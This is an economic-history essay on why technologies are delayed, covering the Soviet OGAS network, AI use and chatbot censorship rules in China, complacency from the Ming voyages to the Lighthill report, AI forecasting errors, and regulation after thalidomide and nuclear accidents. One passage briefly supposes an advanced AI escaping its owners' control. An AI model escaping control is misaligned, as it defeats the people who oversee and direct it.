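In 1962 Victor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, proposed a network to manage the Soviet economy. He called it OGAS, a Russian acronym for "all-state automated system". A centre in Moscow would connect to up to 200 regional centres and 20,000 local ones at factories and offices across the country. Planners would get up-to-date production figures instead of reports that were late and often false.

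*How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), by Benjamin Peters, attributes the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network mostly to opposition from within the government, not to leaders' fear of the free flow of information. The network would have carried economic data between officials, under central control, and the leadership was interested in it for years. The finance ministry and the statistics agency each wanted to run it and did not want the other to. Factory managers had reason to dislike a system that could expose false reports, and many planners might have lost their jobs to it.

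The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, considered the project on October 1, 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against it, and neither the party leader nor the prime minister was there to support it. The Politburo approved a much smaller plan, under which ministries built separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. The state had no general objection to computer networks, since the armed forces had their own.

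The political replacement effect may still have applied to officials just below the leadership. The officials who blocked OGAS were protecting their own positions and budgets, and their superiors did not overrule them. A dictator who wants a technology may need the cooperation of people it would weaken.

It is also uncertain how much the Soviet Union lost. Glushkov expected the full system to take at least 15 years and cost more than the space and nuclear programmes combined. Soviet computers were unreliable and often incompatible, and more data would not have given managers a reason to report honestly. OGAS might therefore have failed even with everyone's support, which makes it a doubtful case of restraint. Glushkov also designed it mainly for planning rather than as a Soviet internet, and it was not nearly ready when officials stopped it.

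### Autocracies and AI

Railways let Nicholas I move troops as well as passengers. AI could be even more useful to an autocrat. Cameras that recognise faces can pick out protesters in a crowd, and software can scan far more messages than human censors can. In the first table, such a technology might raise the ruler's income from 100 to 120 and the chance of keeping power from 95% to 97%, so the ruler would have no reason to block it.

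In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this in China by combining news reports of local unrest with records of local government purchases. After protests, police bought more facial recognition software and cameras. Where police had bought more of this technology, conditions that usually bring people onto the streets, such as good weather, led to less unrest.

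The purchases also helped the companies that made the software. After winning a police contract, a company produced about 50% more new programs than before, including products for ordinary customers. Government contracts bring money and, often, access to large amounts of training data. An autocrat's fear of revolt therefore sped up the development of this technology.

The study is limited because news reports miss many protests, and because governments that buy cameras may use other methods to keep order at the same time. Facial recognition is also unusually well suited to policing. A chatbot that answers millions of people's questions is a greater risk to a government that controls the news, because nobody can check every answer in advance.

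China's policy on AI reflects both the benefit and the risk. In August 2025 its government announced AI Plus, a programme that aims to have AI agents and devices in use across 70% of certain areas of the economy and society by 2027, and 90% by 2030. But since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to prevent it from producing content that could undermine state power. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. By March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services.

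A technical standard from 2024 says companies should test whether their models refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that they should not answer, and no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The second requirement stops companies from simply blocking every sensitive subject. The government wants chatbots that people will use and that give acceptable answers.

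The first wave of chatbots gives a rough idea of the delay. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until it had official approval at the end of August, a little over five months later. Companies could keep improving their models while they waited, and the rules do not cover systems that the public cannot use, so the wait probably delayed research less than it delayed public access.

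Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, by the ChinaTalk estimate given earlier. Political control may explain some of this gap, but American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are a more obvious handicap. China's leaders may have done more damage with their campaign against large internet companies, which began in late 2020 when regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares to the public. Many observers thought the party feared that the owners of these companies were becoming too powerful, although regulators also had ordinary financial reasons to worry about Ant.

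Foreign competition gives China's rulers another reason to adopt AI. They remember the nineteenth century as a time when a technologically backward China lost wars and territory to industrial powers. They see AI as central to their rivalry with the United States, so the model predicts that they would adopt it even if it made them somewhat less secure at home.

The calculation could change if AI became able to act against its owners. A ruler can use AI to monitor a population only while the AI follows orders. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and that it brought risks nobody had faced before. An autocrat who believed that a more advanced system had a one in four chance of escaping control would be back in the first row of the table, with a better than even case for blocking it. But if that ruler expected a rival country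 to build the system anyway, blocking it would offer much less protection.

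## Complacency among leaders and experts

Some leaders hold a technology back, or let it decay, because what they already have seems good enough. An emperor who rejects a railway for fear of revolution, by contrast, recognizes that it could change things. Historians find delay through complacency hard to prove because doing nothing requires no order and so leaves few records, and because leaders who see no need for something new are sometimes right.

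### When a monopolist can afford to wait

A company that looks complacent may have calculated that a new product would reduce its profit. Suppose a monopolist expects to earn 10 from its old product. A new product would earn 12 but take all of the old one's customers, so the company would spend 5 on development to earn only 2 more.

| | Profit without the new product | Profit with it | Gain | Gain after paying 5 |
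|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 10 | 12 | 2 | −3 |
| Entrant | 0 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

Only the entrant invests in the product, so if no entrant can get into the market, customers never get it. Arrow described this replacement effect in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), and Acemoglu and Robinson named the political replacement effect after it.

This applies only if the monopolist feels safe from entrants, however. If it expects an entrant to develop the product anyway, refusing would leave it with nothing, so it too gains 12 by developing the product first.

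The argument is also weaker when the old and new products can sell side by side. One company selling both might earn 18, a gain of 8 over selling the old product alone. An entrant would have to compete with the old product, and a price war might leave it with only 4. In that case, only the monopolist would invest. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that a monopolist has the stronger incentive in its model when the new product is better than the old one.

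AT&T, which controlled most American telephones, fits the basic argument well. By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at its Bell Laboratories, had built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark found in the company's archives that managers had kept the invention off the market because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. German engineers went on to develop tape recording, and Americans learned from captured German machines after the Second World War.

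The closest parallel in AI is Google's delay in releasing a chatbot. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021. Competition from OpenAI's ChatGPT led Google to offer the public a rival in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and less than two years after the LaMDA demonstration. One possible reason for the delay is that Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot could displace. Its executives said instead that false answers would damage the company's reputation.

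### Whether competition speeds innovation

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies, not small competitors, had produced the most conspicuous progress. A company that rivals can easily copy has little reason to invent. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) treats this argument as compatible with the view that competition encourages innovation. Companies innovate when innovation wins them customers and they can keep enough of the profit. *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker, 2007) rejects the idea that Schumpeter's argument leaves it unclear whether antitrust enforcement helps innovation.

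In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues published the best-known attempt to measure the effect. They compared competition in British industries between 1973 and 1994 with the number of patents that companies took out, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an upside-down U. They argue that companies at the same technical level innovate to get ahead of one another, while a company that is far behind gives up because it expects fierce competition to take away whatever it would earn by catching up. Later studies have not always found the same curve. Aamir Hashmi found that patenting by American manufacturers fell slightly as competition rose.

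China's growing exports in the 1990s and 2000s gave economists a better test, because companies in Europe and America had not chosen the new competition. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that companies in twelve European countries patented more and bought more computers when they faced more Chinese imports. They attributed about 14% of Europe's technological upgrading from 2000 to 2007 to this competition. But in the United States, David Autor and colleagues found that companies exposed to Chinese imports cut research spending and took out fewer patents.

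The upside-down U could explain both results if the American companies were further behind or had thinner profits to begin with. But the European result may be wrong, because Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau found that the rise in patenting did not hold under reasonable changes in method. So competition does not always prevent delay. The more reliable lesson from Arrow's example is that entry matters, because a single newcomer can develop what a monopolist has left alone.

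### The end of the Ming voyages

A government has no competitor inside its borders, so it can become complacent, and China is the usual example. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming dynasty sent seven fleets across the Indian Ocean under Admiral Zheng He, some as far as East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 men. Then the voyages stopped, and the court scrapped the navy in the 1460s, according to *China and the World History of Science*. Europeans reached India by sea in 1498 in much smaller ships.

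The court had ordinary reasons to stop the voyages. The fleets carried expensive gifts to foreign rulers and brought back tribute and prestige, but little revenue. The emperor who launched them was also building a new capital at Beijing, occupying Vietnam and leading armies against the Mongols. His successor cancelled the voyages when he took the throne in 1424, and the next emperor allowed only one more. In 1449 the Mongols captured an emperor in battle not far from Beijing, which made the northern frontier the obvious place to spend money. Politics also mattered, since eunuchs ran the voyages and the scholar-officials who controlled the budget disliked them.

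The Ming court's assumption that no danger would come by sea could be called complacent, though it held for the lifetime of everyone who made it. The Ming navy defeated the first Portuguese ships that fought it, in the 1520s, and Chinese merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia, often illegally. China did lose the ability to build and supply enormous fleets. But the case is a poor example of restraint, because those fleets had been of doubtful value to the government that gave them up.

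The voyages have nonetheless become a warning in debates about AI. *Why safety is not safe*, a 2009 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that whatever ended China's progress did more harm than war, plague or famine. It adds that people fear the dangers of new technology but hardly notice the danger of stagnation. One reader replied that the disagreement depends largely on how likely stagnation and catastrophe each are. The voyages do little to settle that question, because contemporaries could see why they ended, and a country can give up one expensive project without ceasing to invent.

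### The Macartney embassy

In 1793 George Macartney, a British envoy, asked the Qianlong emperor to open more ports and accept a permanent ambassador. He brought telescopes, clocks, a planetarium and a model warship to show what British industry could do. The emperor refused every request. He wrote to George III that he set no value on "objects strange or ingenious" (in the best-known translation) and had no use for British manufactures. Twentieth-century writers often quoted this as proof that China's rulers had no idea what was happening in Europe.

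Many historians now read the letter as diplomacy. Joanna Waley-Cohen pointed out in 1993 that Qing emperors had long employed European missionaries as astronomers, mapmakers and gunfounders. A missionary had helped Qianlong with his artillery in the 1770s. The emperor had good reason not to admit any of this to a foreign king who wanted concessions. Henrietta Harrison added in 2017 that after refusing Macartney, Qianlong ordered officials to strengthen the coastal defences in case the British attacked. The scholars who published the court's papers in the 1920s left out most of these orders, which made the court seem to care only about ceremony.

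Some officials seem to have been complacent. Macartney wrote in his journal that when he offered to have his guards demonstrate European drill, a leading general declined because it could hardly be new to him.

### Weapons that seemed good enough

By then Chinese guns had been falling behind for a century. Zhong (2023), in *Stagnation and Degeneration in the History of Science and Technology*, describes how Qianlong's grandfather, the Kangxi emperor, had missionaries cast large numbers of cannon for his wars. In 1689, with the rebels beaten, Taiwan taken and the Russians driven back, he had 61 more heavy guns made, and then largely stopped. Zhong thinks he probably considered the weapons he had sufficient. When the First Opium War with Britain began 150 years later, Chinese foundries were still making guns to the old standard, and the workmanship had declined.

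Zhong thinks this happened repeatedly. Armies of the Han dynasty (206 BC to AD 220) had crossbows with standardised bronze triggers and a graduated scale for aiming. By the eleventh century people had forgotten what the scale was for, and when a tomb robber found a trigger with one, the scientist Shen Kuo had to work out its purpose from geometry. By the Ming dynasty, crossbow makers had gone back to simple levers of wood, bamboo or bone. Chinese handguns also stopped improving after about 1425, until Portuguese guns arrived a century later.

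Zhong uses the term *satisfaction point* for the level at which development stops. China's rulers mainly had to hold off northern nomads and put down peasant revolts, and they already had better weapons than either enemy. Further improvements would have brought little benefit and would have been dangerous if rebels got hold of them. Complacency and fear therefore both led the rulers to put more effort into keeping weapons from other people than into improving them.

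The idea of a satisfaction point is better at describing stagnation than predicting it, because nobody can locate the point until progress has stopped. Zhong attributes the stagnation to an inward-looking civilisation, but Qianlong conquered a huge area of Central Asia in the 1750s. A simpler explanation is that China lacked serious enemies. Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) argues that Chinese weapons improved when China was fighting dangerous opponents and stagnated during long periods of peace. Tokugawa Japan's guns fit this pattern. If Andrade is right, the emperors judged their needs correctly for several generations before making a serious mistake.

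### Counting Chinese inventions

The Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham spent much of his life documenting Chinese science and asked why China, after leading the world in technology for so long, had no industrial revolution. Historians call this the Needham question. They have usually dated China's decline to the sixteenth or seventeenth century.

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, thinks it began a thousand years earlier. With Chinese colleagues and about 40 research assistants, he spent six years turning the inventions recorded by Needham and by Chinese historians into a dataset. It has more than 10,000 entries, from the fifth century BC to the end of the nineteenth century, according to The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). Huang divides the number of inventions by the population. SCCEI's *Lessons of History*, a summary of a talk he gave at Stanford, sets out the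 result:

| Period | Inventions per person |
|---|---|
| 4th century BC to 6th century AD | Highest |
| 6th to 13th century | First decline |
| 13th to 20th century | Second decline |

China was most inventive between about 220 and 580, when rival kingdoms divided it. The Sui dynasty then reunified the country and established the *keju*, a civil service examination that lasted until 1905.

#### Huang's explanation

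Huang blames the examination and political unity. He told the China Leadership Monitor (2023) that the keju tested only classical Confucian texts. Huang and Clair Yang found that a candidate's family made no difference to his score in the first two rounds, when examiners did not know whose paper they were marking. Ambitious boys from ordinary families therefore had good reason to spend their youth studying the same few books. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang says that the system raised literacy but left talented men with only one respectable career, and that those who succeeded rarely questioned the emperor's right to rule.

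This would explain how a whole government could become complacent. It chose its officials for mastering old books, and no rival kingdom was close enough for them to see what they were missing. Huang thinks ordinary people accepted autocracy too, because the examination gave them a fair chance to rise. Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams* reports that he doubts geography or farming explains autocracy's hold on China, since both stayed much the same even when autocracy broke down.

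#### Objections to the dataset

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the hardest period for Huang's thesis to explain. China was mostly unified, and examinations became a much more important route into government, so under his thesis invention should have suffered. Yet Song China produced or developed printing, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass. Huang admits the challenge, but replies that the earlier age of division was still more inventive when he gives major inventions more weight.

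Dividing by population can also hide growth in the number of inventions. Suppose 50 million people make 50 inventions in a century, and later 100 million people make 80. Inventions per person have fallen by a fifth, but people have 60% more new inventions to use. The total matters more for technology, because any number of people can copy an invention. Population figures for the age of division are also unreliable. Officials registered about 56 million people in 157 and only 16 million in 280, partly because weakened governments had lost track of many people. If Huang's estimates do not fully correct for this, they make the period look more inventive than it was.

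The kingdoms of that age were also constantly at war, which may have driven invention. Huang answers that war creates demand for new weapons but not the ideas for them, and that another period of division, in the tenth century, brought no burst of invention. But that period lasted barely 60 years. He plans to separate military inventions from the rest, which would be a fairer test.

Huang counts as an invention whatever Needham and the other historians counted, and their records may be skewed. *A Tradition of Invention* shows that the idea of China as a nation of inventors took shape only in the nineteenth century, when reformers wanted a proud past to build on. A list made for that purpose may favour some periods over others.

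#### Other answers to Needham

Several historians propose causes that have little to do with rulers' attitudes. Mark Elvin argued in 1973 that China's farms were already so productive, and its labour so cheap, that a labour-saving machine earned its owner very little. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as well off as England until the late eighteenth century, which would mean there was no thousand-year failure to explain. He attributed Britain's later lead to coal and colonies.

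O'Brien's *Cosmographies for the Discovery, Development and Diffusion of Useful and Reliable Knowledge* (2018) compares how educated Europeans and Chinese pictured the natural world. Wang's *The Value and Prospect of the Needham Question* (2024) proposes combining several causes. Others doubt the Needham question because it treats Europe's path as normal and China's as a failure. Elman's *Some Comparative Issues in the World History of Science and Technology*, for example, questions the emphasis on failure.

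Huang presented the work at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (*Reframing the Needham Question*, 2025) before his book on the dataset was published. His evidence that invention per person fell early is interesting, but the case that examinations caused the fall is much weaker, because unity, peace and Confucian orthodoxy all spread over the same centuries.

### The Lighthill report

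Experts can delay a technology by advising a government that it is not worth the money. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its supporters had promised.

Lighthill's main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. Programs of the time solved problems largely by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, a six-step problem has a million possible sequences and a twelve-step problem has a trillion. A program that did well on a toy problem could therefore fail completely on a real one. Lighthill thought well of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he saw little value in the work on general-purpose robots that was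 supposed to connect the two.

The council cut its support, and large-scale AI research survived at only a few British universities. Edinburgh had one of the world's most advanced robots, Freddy, which could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, but the project soon ended. Some researchers left, including Geoffrey Hinton, who finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain. He later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Generous funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million computing effort prompted by fear of Japanese competition.

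So British AI was short of funding for about ten years, and Britain lost people and experience. The loss to the world was probably much smaller, because research continued in the United States and elsewhere. Even in Britain, Edinburgh opened a department of artificial intelligence in 1974 and did important work on the programming language Prolog. Lighthill was also largely right about the methods of his day, and AI was not about to work, because no amount of British money would have produced the computers that modern AI needs.

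The report came at the end of a period of high hopes for AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, found that hype about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. Afterwards, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive fairly soon, partly because the earlier optimists had been so wrong.

### Forecasts of AI since 2024

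Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

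| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
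| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a $1 million award for solving any of seven famous problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven.

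Todd attributes part of his error to reading gains in test scores as percentage points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the time it takes to go from 2% to 4% is also enough to go from 10% to 20%, but someone who thinks in points would expect only 12%. Todd also thought the faster progress of 2024 might be temporary, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

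Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which looks too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that predictions made one year ahead were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

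Earlier forecasts have a mixed record too. In 2016, 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their estimates about right overall. Yet most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Overconfidence is a more consistent fault. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, asked his readers to answer forecasting questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and conflicting that at most half could be right, whatever happened. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected too much of AI and among those who expected too little.

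### Underestimating AI and underestimating its risks

A low forecast slows AI only if the people who believe it can withhold money or permission. Lighthill's readers controlled most of the public money for British AI. The superforecasters control very little, and the company leaders and investors who decide how much to spend on AI have been the most optimistic. Complacency about what AI can do has therefore probably delayed it very little since 2024. It may have more effect through local politics, because a voter who thinks AI is mostly hype has less reason to accept a data centre that uses the town's water.

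Underestimating the risks of AI has the opposite effect, because it removes a reason to wait. In the worked example given earlier, with a 30% chance of danger, deploying at once was worth 10, while waiting for a year's study that was certain to give the answer was worth 63. If an official believes the chance of danger is *x*, deploying now seems to be worth 100 − 300*x* and waiting seems to be worth 90(1 − *x*), so deploying now looks better whenever *x* is below about 4.8%. An official who put the danger at 3% when it was really 30% would skip the study and unknowingly give up a gain of 53.

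Someone who thinks AI cannot do much will usually think it cannot do much harm. A government that expected the mathematical results of 2026 to arrive in 2054 would have had no reason to start writing safety rules for systems that capable. An investor who underestimates AI's abilities sees competitors making money from it, but an official who underestimates its dangers may see no sign of the mistake until something goes wrong.

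## Overconfidence, accidents and the restrictions that follow

People who are sure that a technology is safe tend to test it less and protect against fewer kinds of failure. If it then causes a disaster, a government may impose stricter rules than it would have considered before, and those rules can stay in force long after the public has stopped worrying. Moving too fast can therefore delay a technology. The scientists at Asilomar avoided this by agreeing on rules before anything had gone wrong.

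It is harder to show that a particular accident caused a particular delay. A technology's supporters, for instance, may find it easier to blame an overreaction to an accident than to admit that the product cost too much.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. It advertised the drug as completely safe without having tested it on pregnant animals, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, thalidomide had deformed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

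The United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. But companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors as experiments, with almost no supervision. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

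In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to show the FDA their plans before testing it on people. A drug could also no longer go on sale automatically because the FDA had not acted by a deadline. According to Greene and Podolsky (2012), the law laid the groundwork for the phased clinical trials that companies run today.

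Most of this had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on high drug prices and on new drugs that did patients little good, and the thalidomide accident got him the votes he needed. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think even the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. The accident probably influenced when Congress acted more than what it required.

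### Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical each year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) set out to measure how much of this fall the law had caused.

The difficulty was that the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market and introduce new ones to close the gap:

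new drugs this year = 0.67 × (drugs wanted − drugs already on the market)

In Peltzman's equation, if companies wanted 60 more drugs than they had, they would introduce about 40 that year. He estimated the number wanted from earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors, using figures for 1948 to 1962. The equation reproduces the drop in introductions after 1959 and predicts that they would have recovered to about 41 a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

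He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drugs. In Seidman's summary, patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs but lost $350 million to $450 million because there were fewer new drugs, less information about them and less competition between companies.

This method cannot separate the law's effects from those of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several possible changes. Chemists might have found the easiest drugs already. Companies might have adopted better and more expensive safety tests without being told to. Thalidomide itself might have made doctors and companies wary of new drugs, whatever the law required.

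Britain offered a way to check, because these changes should have affected it too, but it did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues compared the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered per dollar of research. Here the figure for 1966–70 is set at 100 in both countries:

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
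| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

By 1966–70, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except the American law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1. More detailed versions of the calculation gave 1.8 to 2.3, or more than a third of the total rise in the cost of a new drug. So the law had a large effect, but a much smaller one than Peltzman thought.

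Britain is an imperfect comparison. It began its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. Both facts would make the American law's effect look smaller than it was. More seriously, the British figures cover only two years before the law. But British productivity fell faster after Britain's stricter rules took effect in 1971, which supports the idea that such rules reduce productivity.

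The FDA told a Senate hearing in 1973 that the country had lost only unimportant drugs. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman mentioned two, including practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain. British doctors largely stopped using it in 1975, after it damaged some patients' eyes. One bad example does not refute an estimate based on hundreds of drugs, but Peltzman's tax figure leaves out any injuries that the law prevented.

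Political pressure helped keep the FDA cautious after the alarm had passed. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that Congress had often held hearings to criticise the approval of a drug but had never held one about a failure to approve a drug. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new drugs for the heart and circulation, which some of its staff blamed on one unusually suspicious official.

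The FDA later sped up its reviews, but companies still have to prove that their drugs work. Jim O'Neill, whom President Trump chose for a senior health post, had earlier proposed going back to requiring proof of safety alone, according to the Manhattan Institute. Others now defend the rule for reasons unrelated to thalidomide. Ramachandran (2025) told a Senate committee that the FDA had helped the biotechnology industry advance, partly by setting clear standards.

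### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, so it could not have caused the collapse in orders.

Overconfidence had already hurt the industry in another way. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, describes how companies rushed to build larger reactors before they had learned much from smaller ones. They started building some with as little as 10% of the design complete, then had to pay for changes during construction.

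Engineers were also too confident about safety. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio and operators misread what was happening, but nobody passed on a clear warning to other plants. A valve of the same kind later stuck open at a similar reactor at Three Mile Island, where the operators cut off the cooling water and part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the belief that reactors were safe had grown into a conviction after years without a serious injury to the public. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have not convincingly linked any deaths to it.

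The most expensive reactors completed after the accident cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with roughly $1,000 in the 1960s, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Korzekwa blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase in American construction costs. But costs were rising fast before 1979, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

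Koomey gives more weight to slower growth in demand. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities planned their reactors on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed to about 3%. Utilities usually want 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but from 1975 to 1984 they had between 30% and 41% more. They had little reason to order more reactors, and some had reason to slow down the ones they were building.

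Interest rates, which reached about 20% around 1980, made the delays much more expensive. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion at a steady pace and pays 10% interest. By the end of construction, it will owe about $1.4 billion if the work takes seven years and about $1.9 billion if it takes 12. The average construction time rose by about five years during the 1970s, according to Time.

According to the Wilson Quarterly, 53% of people in one poll before the accident supported building more nuclear plants and 29% opposed it, but afterwards a majority were opposed. Regulators also demanded many changes to plants. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took especially long to finish, perhaps because they were too far along in 1979 to change cheaply. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985. The accident therefore delayed or stopped some reactors that were under construction, but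 hardly any new ones were being ordered by then.

#### Costs in other countries

Costs also rose in France, West Germany and Canada, which had no comparable accident, though they rose less than in the United States. France built one standard design repeatedly, usually taking 65 to 90 months per reactor, and costs within that series rose only modestly. South Korea still builds reactors in series and pays $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, according to figures Pielke quotes, compared with close to $10,000 for the newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia. Few outsiders have been able to verify the South Korean costs.

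The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* uses data from 349 reactors in seven countries to argue that rising costs are not inevitable. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the study leaves out interest, which is a large part of the cost when construction is slow, and that it selects its data, for instance by ignoring problems with the French figures. Even so, the differences between countries are too large for accidents to explain, since every country heard about Three Mile Island and some went on building reactors quickly.

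### Chernobyl

Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, examined reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, reduced construction around the world and that Three Mile Island did not. In some regions Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Interest rates made no clear difference in her data, which counts somewhat against Koomey's explanation, at least outside the United States. An earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann found that both accidents reduced construction.

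Countries reacted in different ways. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country closed all its plants. Finland put off a new reactor but started building one in 2005. Sweden had voted after Three Mile Island to give up nuclear power by 2010, but it later opened new reactors and still runs several.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl was concentrated in democracies, and suggest that competing industries exploited the public's fear. In the United States, politicians who received money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after the accident. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often. They did not speak more about other safety issues, so a general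 concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that air pollution from the extra fossil fuel burned in place of the lost reactors shortened lives by a total of 318 million years worldwide. They warn readers not to take the number literally. The American share, 141 million years, is especially doubtful because American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so it is unclear which ones Chernobyl stopped.

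They also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates to make up for the new ones they had not built, and that these old reactors were more likely to have accidents. Fear of nuclear accidents may therefore have made the remaining plants more dangerous.

### Germany's exit

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power more than a decade before the Fukushima accident, which usually gets the blame. In 2000 a government that included the Green Party agreed with the industry to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the deadline into the 2030s. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, whose owner had not prepared for such a high wave, and three reactors melted down. Some 250,000 Germans protested. Merkel shut eight of the country's 17 reactors almost immediately and returned to the 2022 deadline.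 The last three closed in April 2023.

Fukushima shortened the lives of the newest reactors by about a decade compared with Merkel's extension, but it changed much less compared with the agreement of 2000.

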